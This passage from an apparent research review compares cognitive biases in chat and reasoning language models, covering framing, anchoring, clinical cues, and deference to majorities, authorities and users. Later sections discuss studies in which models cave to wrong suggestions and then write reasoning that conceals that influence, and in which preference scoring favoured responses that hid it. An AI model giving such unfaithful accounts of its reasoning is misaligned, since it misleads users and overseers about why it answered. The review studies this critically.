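The reversals may come from the scoring. In its most common form, the benchmark's own formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer and multiplies the result by a direction parameter *k*, which is +1 or −1. Kraishan's published formula uses the benchmark's *k* but subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. Suppose *k* is +1, the control answer is option 6 on a seven-point scale and the treatment answer is option 4. The two formulas give

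$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{6-4}{6} = +0.33 \qquad\qquad \text{Kraishan: } \frac{4-6}{7-1} = -0.33$$

If the study used the benchmark's values of *k* unchanged, every bias scored this way would have the wrong sign. Anchoring could be an exception, because the benchmark also has a longer formula that measures how far each answer lies from a reference point. If that point is the anchor and the anchor is high, an answer that moves up towards it gets a positive score from both formulas.

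The benchmark's original results fit this explanation. The 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested averaged +0.41 on framing, +0.39 on anchoring and +0.33 on loss aversion. Only two of the 30 biases, status-quo bias and the disposition effect, had strongly negative scores, and neither is among the six here. Flipping the negative signs in the table would make the two studies' results consistent.

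This is only a suspicion, because Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction. The analysis may have adjusted *k*, or the code may differ from the printed formula. The code and data are public, so scoring one framing vignette by hand would probably settle the question. Until someone does this, the reversals of framing, loss aversion and escalation are doubtful.

The comparison of thinking on and off uses only the sizes of the scores, so it doesn't depend on whether their signs are correct. The signs do matter for a secondary result, that the average signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative as the models used more tokens. Kraishan interprets this as a drift further from human behaviour, but if the signs are wrong, thinking may have made these models slightly more human-like.

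### Reversal and resistance to framing

If the reversal is real, it wouldn't contradict the earlier findings that reasoning models resist framing. Kraishan points out that Knipper and colleagues would treat an answer that moves the opposite way as free of the bias. The tasks also differ, since a manager's rating of a project may give a model no numbers to convert.

Kraishan also suggests that newer models may behave differently from those in the original benchmark, but evidence from another framing task makes this less likely. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models, most of them released in 2025, that were either chat models or had thinking turned off. One scenario offers a choice between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A mirrored version describes the certain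 option as 400 people dying.

All six models showed the classic human framing effect. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the options were worded as gains, but 38% of the time when they were worded as losses. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points, and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79. Gemini can think before answering, so running the same scenarios with its thinking on would be an easy and useful test.

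The researchers varied how much information the models had, rather than whether they used thinking, by letting them read up to four cards about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 with four cards. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the cards count against the risky option. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option almost always, so anything that favours it will narrow the gap, even if the model is still just as sensitive to wording.

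Framing also affects advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes questions in which the same probability appeared as a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed in 32% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. All seven models also rated the risk as higher on average under loss wording.

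Still, changing the scenario can evidently reverse a framing effect, so five vignettes can't show how a model responds to framing in general. When Imperatrice and colleagues edited the classic problem for Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities, loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 percentage points, the opposite of the usual effect in humans.

### Whether preference tuning overcorrects

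Kraishan suggests that heavy preference tuning may have caused the reversals by pushing the models past neutrality. This effect would go further than the drop in human-like errors that Hagendorff and colleagues found in ChatGPT. If Kraishan is right, human feedback changes cognitive biases a great deal, but in the opposite direction to what the rater-transfer hypothesis predicts.

Kraishan acknowledges that the study can't test this explanation. A test would require scores from the same model before and after preference tuning, and the panel has no base models or intermediate checkpoints. The explanation also has to account for the models in the original benchmark, which showed positive framing effects even though developers had tuned many of them on preferences too.

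Kraishan finds loss aversion the most suggestive example, because the models make the same choices as an agent that maximises expected value would. But training on mathematics could teach a model to do that without any human raters. The score is also a problem, because if an expected-value maximiser would answer the control and treatment versions differently, the difference between them is relevant to the decision, and a model that responds to it may simply be calculating.

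### Anchoring in other experiments

Anchoring is the best-supported human-like bias in Kraishan's data. The average score was +0.163, which means the anchor moved the answer by about 16 percentage points on a budget scale from 0% to 100%. Model averages ranged from +0.11 for the thinking version of Qwen3 to +0.20 for Claude without thinking.

A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the average by 0.015, or about a tenth. The reduction appeared on all five vignettes and in five of the seven models. It was not quite statistically significant (p = .057), and a sign test on five vignettes can't give a p-value below .0625 even when all five change in the same direction.

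Reasoning models look better in Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. On 60 questions, the model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than an anchor, then gave its own estimate. The researchers asked each question repeatedly with a high and a low anchor and computed

$$\text{anchoring index} = \left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

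An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. On another 40 questions, the model saw an irrelevant number before making its estimate. In one, a slot machine stopped on 114, and the model then estimated the weight of a pelican. A question counted as showing anchoring if the effect was statistically significant and above a minimum size.

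| Model | Index on the 60 questions | Anchored, of the 60 | Anchored, of the 40 | Anchored overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |

The two reasoning models, R1 and Qwen3, were the least anchored of the 11 tested, but R1's lead over GPT-4o was only about two questions in a hundred. Qwen3 had an advantage because, to save money, the team asked it each of the 60 questions only 30 times per anchor instead of 100, which makes an effect of the same size less likely to reach significance. No model was tested alongside a closely related one or with thinking both on and off. The reasoning models are also among the largest, and anchoring was generally weaker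 in larger models.

The same team tried to add thinking to two small chat models without changing their weights. In the most promising method, the model first set a standard for judging the question and then answered. This reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at about 40% for Qwen2.5-7B, where losses on the pelican type of question offset gains on the fjord type. Telling the models to think carefully made both slightly worse. Like Kraishan's results, these are mixed and don't support a general claim that thinking removes anchoring.

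The best case for reasoning models comes from bargaining. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models haggle over 161 items from an online marketplace, with the seller either uninstructed or told to open above its target price. They scored the buyer's result as

$$u = \frac{p_{\max} - p}{p_{\max} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

where *p* is the agreed price. The score is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays the most it should accept. For an apartment with a buyer's target of $1,530 and a maximum of $2,244, GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and OpenAI's o1 at $1,950 after the same opening offer. Their scores were −0.22 and +0.41.

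The table shows how much the buyer's score fell, on average, when the seller opened high.

| Buyer | Not told about the tactic | Told about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ resisted the seller's high opening offer better than Qwen2.5 in both conditions. o1 did no better than GPT-4o until the prompt warned it about the seller's tactic, but it used that warning much more effectively. Takenami and colleagues attribute the improvement to longer deliberation, but the models in each pair were also trained differently, which could equally be responsible. Even if training explains the difference, QwQ's training also included general reward models, so the effect couldn't be attributed to verifiable rewards alone.

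An opening offer can act as an anchor, but it also gives the buyer information about what the seller hopes to get. A buyer who likes to meet halfway will pay more after a high opening offer without misjudging the item's value. Both reasoning models also got better prices when the seller had no special instructions, so the experiment at least partly measures bargaining skill.

### Clinical cases

Medical exam questions are useful for testing bias because they have known correct answers that a model can't find by arithmetic. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* introduced BiasMedQA, which adds misleading sentences to questions from the American medical licensing exam. The sentences imitate seven biases, including recency bias (giving too much weight to recent cases) and frequency bias (favouring a common diagnosis). In the original tests, the added sentences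 reduced accuracy by 10% to 26%, depending on the model.

*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* used the benchmark's 1,273 cases to compare Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning versions. Qwen3-32B has a setting that turns thinking on or off, so its two versions probably share the same weights. Llama 3.3 has no such setting, so its reasoning version must be a separately trained model, most likely the R1 distillation.

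Reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.0 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen3, but it didn't consistently prevent bias in either model. It made several biases worse in Llama, with odds ratios of 0.5 for recency and 0.6 for frequency.

A model can become both more accurate and more vulnerable to bias. Suppose the chat version gets 70% of the neutral questions right, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4.0 gives the reasoning version 90%. Suppose also that a recency cue multiplies both versions' odds by 0.6, and that the ratio of 0.5 further multiplies the reasoning version's odds. The chat version then falls to 58% and the reasoning version to 74%. The reasoning version loses more, 16 points against 12, but still gets more questions right.

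Prompts reduced bias more than reasoning did. Telling the models to guard against bias cut the odds of a biased answer by 40% in both families, and showing them examples of biased answers cut the odds by 90% for Llama and 75% for Qwen3. The examples may have taught the models to recognise the misleading sentences in this benchmark, which wouldn't necessarily help with a real patient.

Other results on the same benchmark favour a reasoning model. In *HALF* (2025), o4-mini's accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average when the cues appeared, the least of any model tested, while DeepSeek-V3's fell by 25 points from frequency cues alone. But o4-mini also had the highest accuracy without cues, 92.5%, and a model that can answer correctly without a hint has less need of one. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* (2026) summarises an editorial by Rodman and Zwaan suggesting that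 doctors' apparent biases may likewise often reflect gaps in knowledge.

A radiology study fits this explanation. According to RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, Dietrich and colleagues gave five reasoning and five non-reasoning models 400 exam questions with four options each. A prominent but misleading fact lowered average accuracy from 84.8% to 80.4% on text questions. On image questions, where the models were weaker, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 19.9%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on the image questions fell disproportionately for the non-reasoning models, but they were also less accurate overall, so the larger drop may again reflect a difference in knowledge.

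### Less bias through rigid answers

A low bias score can also be misleading when a clinical decision has no single right answer, as is often the case. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested AI models on vignettes for ten biases. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, many of the effects were larger than in practising doctors. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten medical scenarios and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. One model mitigated six of the ten biases. Hindsight bias, the post hoc fallacy (assuming that what came first was the cause) and two others persisted across the models.

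The model that mitigated six biases also gave inflexible recommendations, which the study calls intransigence. It measured this with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p_i* is the share of answers that give recommendation *i*. A model that splits evenly between two treatments has an entropy of 1 bit, one that splits 95 to 5 has 0.29, and one that always recommends the same treatment has 0. If a model recommends surgery every time under both wordings of a case, its bias score is zero, whether or not surgery is a sensible choice for every such patient. In all ten scenarios, the models' recommendations differed significantly from the physicians'.

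Rigid answers can also hide a bias. In the edited framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, so a bias score based on its choices would be zero, even though the wording had shifted its probabilities by about 11 points. Reasoning models may be especially prone to this because RLVR can concentrate a model on fewer answers. Studies that compare them with chat models should therefore report how varied the answers are and, where possible, the answer probabilities.

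## Deference to majorities, authorities and users in finished models

Raters have a reason to reward deference, but no obvious reason to reward anchoring or framing effects. They often already have an opinion on the question, and an answer that shares it will look correct to them. Deference therefore fits the rater-transfer hypothesis better than the other biases covered so far. If raters' rewards are the main source of deference, reasoning models should defer less than chat models.

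### The evidence against raters

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) makes the best-known case that human preference data rewards agreement with the user. The study described pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset using 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

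*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this claim. It examines the same dataset and two others, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured corrections over agreement on most prompts. Raters seem to favour agreement, but the preference is small and uneven, so deference probably has other causes too.

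### Ninety per cent of people

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared deference in five released models. Four of them form two pairs, each with a reasoning model and a related chat model: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3. The fifth, GPT-4o, is a chat model with no related reasoning model in the study.

The models acted as judges on eight datasets of 100 items each. Four contained pairs of answers labelled by preference, and the judge had to pick the better one. The other four contained ten-option factual questions on maths, chemistry, history and psychology. To create majority pressure, the researchers added a sentence such as "90% of people believe option A is better", always in favour of the wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost on the preference datasets.

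| Judge | Type | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 36 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 21 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 44 | 35 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 45 | 36 | 30 | 19 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chat | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 37 |

Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion and show no improvement in robustness. R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four datasets, and the distilled Llama lost less than the original on three. On Emerton, for example, R1's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while V3's fell from 0.70 to 0.25.

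These figures don't show that raters cause deference either. GPT-4o is a chat model tuned on human feedback, and its score fell by far the least, from 0.76 to 0.65 on Emerton. The gap between GPT-4o and the other two chat models is more than twice the gap between R1 and V3, so whatever makes GPT-4o resistant matters more here than whether a model is a reasoning model.

The measurements are also noisy. V3's accuracy on Emerton before any cue was 0.70 in this experiment but 0.54 in another from the same paper. A difference of a few points on one dataset is therefore weak evidence, but R1's average lead of 12 points over V3 is harder to attribute to noise.

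The majority cue had much less effect on the factual questions, where R1 lost about two points on average and V3 about three. Wang and colleagues credit reasoning models with more resilience on facts, but R1 scored higher mostly because it knew more answers before the cue. In maths, R1 lost more than V3, falling from 0.92 to 0.82 while V3 fell from 0.56 to 0.54. The history and psychology results also need checking, because each reasoning model has identical figures for both subjects. In the paper's other experiments, R1's history accuracy before any cue was lower, so the history figures may be a copy of the psychology ones.

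### When following the majority is reasonable

A claim about what most people believe is evidence, so a judge that changes its answer isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a judge is right 73% of the time, as R1 was on Emerton, and majorities are right 90% of the time. If the two disagree, and their errors are independent, the odds that the majority is right rather than the judge are

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.73/0.27} = \frac{9}{2.7} \approx 3.3$$

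The judge should follow the majority. But if the judge is right 92% of the time, as R1 was in maths, its odds of being right are 11.5 to 1 and it should keep its answer. The 90% figure is an assumption, but it is most plausible for preference questions, where the correct answer is supposed to be the one people prefer. R1's ten-point loss in maths is therefore better evidence of a bias than its much larger loss on Emerton.

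One of R1's written traces looks less reasonable. Asked to choose between two answers about a character in a story, R1 first noted that both contained the same facts. It then noticed that 90% of people preferred answer A, reasoned that it must be missing something, gave more weight to context and chose A. The majority's view had changed R1's standard, but R1 presented the result as its own assessment.

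Models can also ignore majorities when told to. Adding advice to the system prompt, such as to make up one's own mind first, raised V3's accuracy on Truthy under majority pressure from 0.43 to 0.72 and R1's from 0.50 to 0.68. Both models then scored higher than they did without any cue. A few sentences can evidently remove the deference without retraining.

Other experiments suggest that models defer most when they can't check the answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports how often 23 models yielded to a unanimous but wrong group. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the rates ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% and varied with the models' accuracy rather than their size. Across the benchmark's 57 subjects, yielding was more common where accuracy was lower (correlation −0.92). On a set of short factual questions, models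 yielded more often when the answer was a number (77.5%) than when it was a person's name (59.8%).

Deference also depends on how plausible the suggestion is. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models readily adopted a group's answer that was close to their own but almost never a distant one, and ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five. This is roughly what one would expect if the models treat the group's answer as evidence, since a simple tendency to please would probably depend less on plausibility.

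Greater ability seems to do little to prevent conformity when a question has no right answer. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested models in social scenarios and found conformity of 79% in DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, and 64% in GPT-4o-mini, the weakest. The paper suggests that training methods such as RLHF explain the pattern, but it compares only finished models.

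### Citations and professors

To test for authority bias, Wang and colleagues attached a false endorsement to the wrong answer. On the preference datasets, a made-up academic citation did little harm, and average accuracy on Emerton rose by eight points. The researchers suggest the citation may prompt a model to check more thoroughly. Chance is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain. GPT-4o had the largest rise, from 0.66 to 0.80, but its starting figure was probably unusually low, since its accuracy on Emerton without a cue was between 0.76 and 0.80 in the other three experiments.

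False authority did much more harm on factual questions. The table shows the accuracy lost in each subject, in percentage points.

| Judge | Maths | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 19 | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | −1 | 2 |

R1 resisted authority far better than V3 in maths and chemistry, where it can often work out the answer, but no better in history and psychology, where it mostly has to remember the answer. If R1 deferred less because raters had less influence on its training, the advantage should appear in all four subjects, so skill at calculation explains the pattern better. GPT-4o again lost the least on average. The distilled Llama lost more than the original in three of the four subjects, so learning to write like a reasoning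 model evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to authority.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models resist appeals to authority better on preference questions than on factual ones. The difference may have another cause, since the cue in their printed factual example is much stronger. In that example, a renowned Harvard professor names the answer outright, while the preference example only has a book title in brackets after the answer.

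### The answer that comes last

Position bias means favouring an option because of where it appears. Wang and colleagues placed the better of two answers first or last and compared the accuracy of the models judging them. They conclude that reasoning models consistently favour the last option, perhaps because their training examples start with reasoning and end with the answer.

However, a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, had the strongest preference for the last option. Averaged over the preference datasets, V3 was 35 percentage points more accurate when the better answer came last than when it came first, compared with 11 points for R1 and 5 for the distilled Llama. On Emerton, V3 chose the better answer 93% of the time when it came last and 39% when it came first, compared with 85% and 60% for R1. Of the two DeepSeek models, the reasoning model was less biased, which is consistent with the weak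 order effects that Ge and colleagues found in reasoning models choosing between gambles.

V3's preference also reversed on the factual questions. In chemistry, it scored 0.57 when the correct option was the first of ten and 0.37 when it was the last. A general habit of treating the last option as the conclusion would not produce that reversal. R1 scored 0.92 and 0.91 in the same two positions.

To test their explanation, the researchers put the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. This increased the preference for the later answer, an effect they call superficial reflection bias. The test doesn't establish that the bias comes from reasoning training rather than from raters. R1 uses such phrases when it reconsiders, but V3 reacted in a similar way, which the researchers attribute to training data the DeepSeek models share. The published test covers only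 DeepSeek-family models, so running it on GPT-4o and the original Llama would help show whether the phrase affects chat models in general.

### Reasoning that resists and reasoning that covers up

Human raters may have been more likely to reward deference to the user than deference to majorities or authorities. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested deference to the user in six models, of which only OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model. They first asked each question neutrally, then added a wrong suggestion, either from the user ("I think the answer might be...") or from a Stanford professor. Each model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often models that had first answered correctly switched to the suggested wrong answer.

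| Model | User, direct | User, step by step | Professor, direct | Professor, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |

Reasoning reduced deference in five of the six models, often by more than half. Four of those five are chat models, so reasoning can reduce deference without training on verifiable rewards. Reasoning increased deference in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate roughly doubled when a user made the suggestion. o3-mini deferred least with step-by-step reasoning, but the study includes no matching chat model, and o3-mini probably reasons internally even when asked for a direct answer.

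The professor's opinion usually swayed models more than the user's did. This counts slightly against the rater-transfer hypothesis, because raters who like to see their own views confirmed would teach a model to agree with the user, not with a stranger. But a professor's opinion is better evidence, and raters may also prefer answers that respect expertise. Models also switched more often when their original answer had been wrong, which again suggests that deference increases with uncertainty.

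Studies of group pressure and long conversations found similar results. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), an instruction to reason step by step cut conformity to a unanimous majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that reasoning models gave way to users less than chat models did. Chat models tended to agree at once, whereas reasoning models that gave in usually offered arguments and context first.

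Such arguments can hide the deference. Feng and colleagues followed it through the reasoning of the three small open chat models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. At ten points in each text, they used a trained probe to estimate from the model's internal state which answer it was leaning towards. Their measure is

$$\Delta L = \text{logit}(t_u) - \text{logit}(t_s)$$

where *t_u* is the answer the model gave to the neutral question and *t_s* is the suggested one. A logit is a raw score that the network converts into a probability, so a positive ΔL means that the model is leaning towards its own answer. When reasoning led a model to give in, ΔL started out positive and fell along the way. When reasoning rescued a model that had given in under direct answering, ΔL rose. The suggestion therefore doesn't settle the outcome before the reasoning starts.

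The models' written reasoning often gave no sign that a suggestion had influenced them. When models gave in on factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly ended with the suggested one. Less often, it contained a calculation error or an invented fact that supported the suggestion. On questions of opinion, models listed only the advantages of the suggested view. Even models that recovered seldom mentioned the suggestion they had resisted.

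Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive, which may be too strong. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters make calculation errors even when the user hasn't suggested an answer. To say how many errors result from deference, one would need to know how often the models make them on neutral questions. The text analysis also covers only chat models, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models hide deference in the same way.

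### Whether models state what swayed them

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to exam questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and picked out the cases where a model switched to the cued answer. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's reasoning described the cue as an influence on its answer. Merely repeating the cue didn't count. All the models, including the chat models, had to think step by step.

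The table compares three reasoning models with related chat models, giving the reasoning model's figure first. In the "Are you sure?" cue, the user questions the model's first answer.

| Pair | Switched for professor | Switched after "Are you sure?" | Stated professor's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 18.7% / 15.3% | 4.5% / 22.4% | 59% / 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Flash | 8.1% / 9.7% | 30.9% / 31.2% | 68% / 13% |
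| QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.4% / 12.4% | 7.2% / 14.2% | 47% / 5% |

The reasoning models were no better at resisting the professor, but they acknowledged his influence far more often. The "Are you sure?" results fit the rater-transfer hypothesis better, since R1 gave in to a doubting user much less often than V3 did. But when models did give in, almost none of them acknowledged it. The Gemini figure for this cue is unreliable because another table in the paper lists the reasoning model's switching rate as 0%.

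Reasoning models write two to five times as much as chat models, so they might mention a cue just because they mention more things. Chua and Evans checked how often a model credited the professor when his opinion had made no difference. When R1 said that the professor had influenced it, his opinion had changed the answer 63% of the time. For the Gemini reasoning model, the figure was 24%. All three reasoning models still did better than if they had credited the professor at random.

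The two kinds of reward may explain the difference in openness. A verifier's reward doesn't depend on whether a response acknowledges the professor's influence or contains an invented justification, whereas a preference reward model may give the confident invention a higher score. Chua and Evans had no access to the companies' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses that reached the same answer. The response that hid the professor's influence scored higher in 74% to 84% of the pairs that weren't tied, depending on which model wrote them.

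Human feedback might make models less open about deference even if it doesn't make them defer more. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for human raters and scored how well the responses followed instructions. Choosing the shorter response also favoured responses that hid the cue, so a preference for brevity might be enough to explain the result. Imitation can make a model more open without a new reward. The distilled Llama-70B stated the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did.

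Other studies give very different rates for the same model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that R1 acknowledged only 39% of the hints that had changed its answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. They also found that training on correct outcomes improved these rates modestly and then stopped helping. Young tested 12 open reasoning models with the same six types of hint and found a rate of 74.8% for R1. Young's hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have changed, and the judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

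The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured rate. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models in Young's study acknowledged the professor in 53.9% of the cases where he had swayed them. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 97.3% for the same responses. Rates from different studies are therefore hardly comparable, but those for R1 and V3 can be compared because one judge applied the same standard to both.

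A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A user who reads only the answer may therefore learn little more about the hint from a reasoning model than from a chat model.

### Biases that nobody planted

The advantage in openness disappeared when researchers looked for biases they had not planted. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model propose features that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's gender or tone of writing. For each feature, it rewrote the same application in two versions. A feature counted as an unstated bias if it significantly changed the approval rate but the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

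On loan applications, QwQ-32B and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each had three unstated biases. The average effect was 21 extra approvals per thousand applications for QwQ and 25 for the chat model. Both models favoured applicants from ethnic minorities. QwQ also favoured women, and the chat model favoured formal writing. Of the features with a significant effect, QwQ cited 96 out of 99 often enough to pass the 30% threshold, and the chat model cited 104 out of 107.

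Under the same threshold, the professor's influence would count as stated for R1, at 59%, and as unstated for V3, at 7%, so the threshold is not what hides the difference. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest instead that a model can recognise and describe a planted cue because it is an explicit signal, whereas a natural bias is part of what the network has learned and is harder to put into words. The sentence about the professor includes the suggested answer, so a model that follows it can report something specific, but a loan application contains no instruction to favour women.

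The size of the effect probably matters too. The professor cue changed nearly one in five of R1's answers, but gender changed QwQ's approval rate by only about two percentage points. An effect that small can decide only borderline applications, where income and debt provide most of the reasons and the model can accurately cite them. The tests also differ in that Chua and Evans looked only at cues they had planted, while both models already cited most of the features in the loan test, which left little room for a reasoning model to do better.

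Some influences may also be less acceptable to mention. Chua and Evans suggest that citing a professor may seem more acceptable to a model than admitting that it gave in to a user's doubt, and that citing an applicant's ethnicity would be even less acceptable. Young's results complicate this idea, because the models acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, more often than they acknowledged a professor.

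Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that RLVR may change which biases a model has without making it more open about them. For this one task, the evidence supports the claim that the two models are similarly open reasonably well, but not the claim that their biases differ. When the researchers ran their method on another model with five random seeds, it didn't find exactly the same biases each time, so chance could explain why gender appeared in one list and formal writing in the other. QwQ was also trained with a mixed reward, so comparing these two models can't cleanly separate the effects of verifiers from those of raters.

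## Biases followed through successive training stages of one model

A difference in bias between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5 could have many causes besides the reward. Checkpoints of one model from before and after the RLVR stage give a much cleaner comparison because they share the same earlier training, including the pretraining text and preference pairs. Any difference in bias between them comes from the RLVR stage, though the cause may be the additional training itself rather than what the verifier rewards.

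Checkpoints also make it easier to control for differences in knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 resisted a false authority better than DeepSeek-V3 in subjects where it could work out the answer. Researchers can take two neighbouring checkpoints, keep only the questions that both answer correctly without a hint, and test which checkpoint a misleading hint affects more.

### Cues and susceptibility

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one family of biases through the training of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. They added cues to multiple-choice questions on knowledge, logic and common sense. A cue is text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it, and here it always pointed to a wrong option. There were four main types:

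- **Suggested answer:** the user says something like "I think the answer is B".
- **Prior commitment:** the prompt contains an invented earlier answer and attributes it to the model.
- **Distractor fact:** the prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.
- **Wrong example:** the prompt shows the same question earlier, with the wrong option marked as correct.

Of the cues, only the suggested answer closely resembles the agreement that raters might reward. Gupta and colleagues also used two other cues, an argument for the wrong option and a misleading pattern in the examples, to check whether their results held for new cues. In a separate graded set, they phrased the suggested answer more mildly, for instance as a random guess or with an admission of ignorance.

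They measured the effect in two ways. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and switches to the cued option with it. Susceptibility also captures smaller shifts:

$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{cue}) - p(X \mid \text{no cue})$$

Here *X* is the wrong option that the cue points to. If a model gives *X* a probability of 5% without the cue and 35% with it, its susceptibility is 0.30, even if the correct option is still the most probable.

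Most of the probabilities come from the model's scores for the option letters at the start of its answer, so it cannot reason in writing first. For the checkpoints with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the highest-scoring letter matched the model's written answer in at least 94% of the prompts checked.

### Cue-following before any tuning

Base models already follow cues. The table shows how often each model followed the cue, in plain text and in chat format. Each comparison uses only questions that both the base model and its tuned version answered correctly without the cue.

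| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

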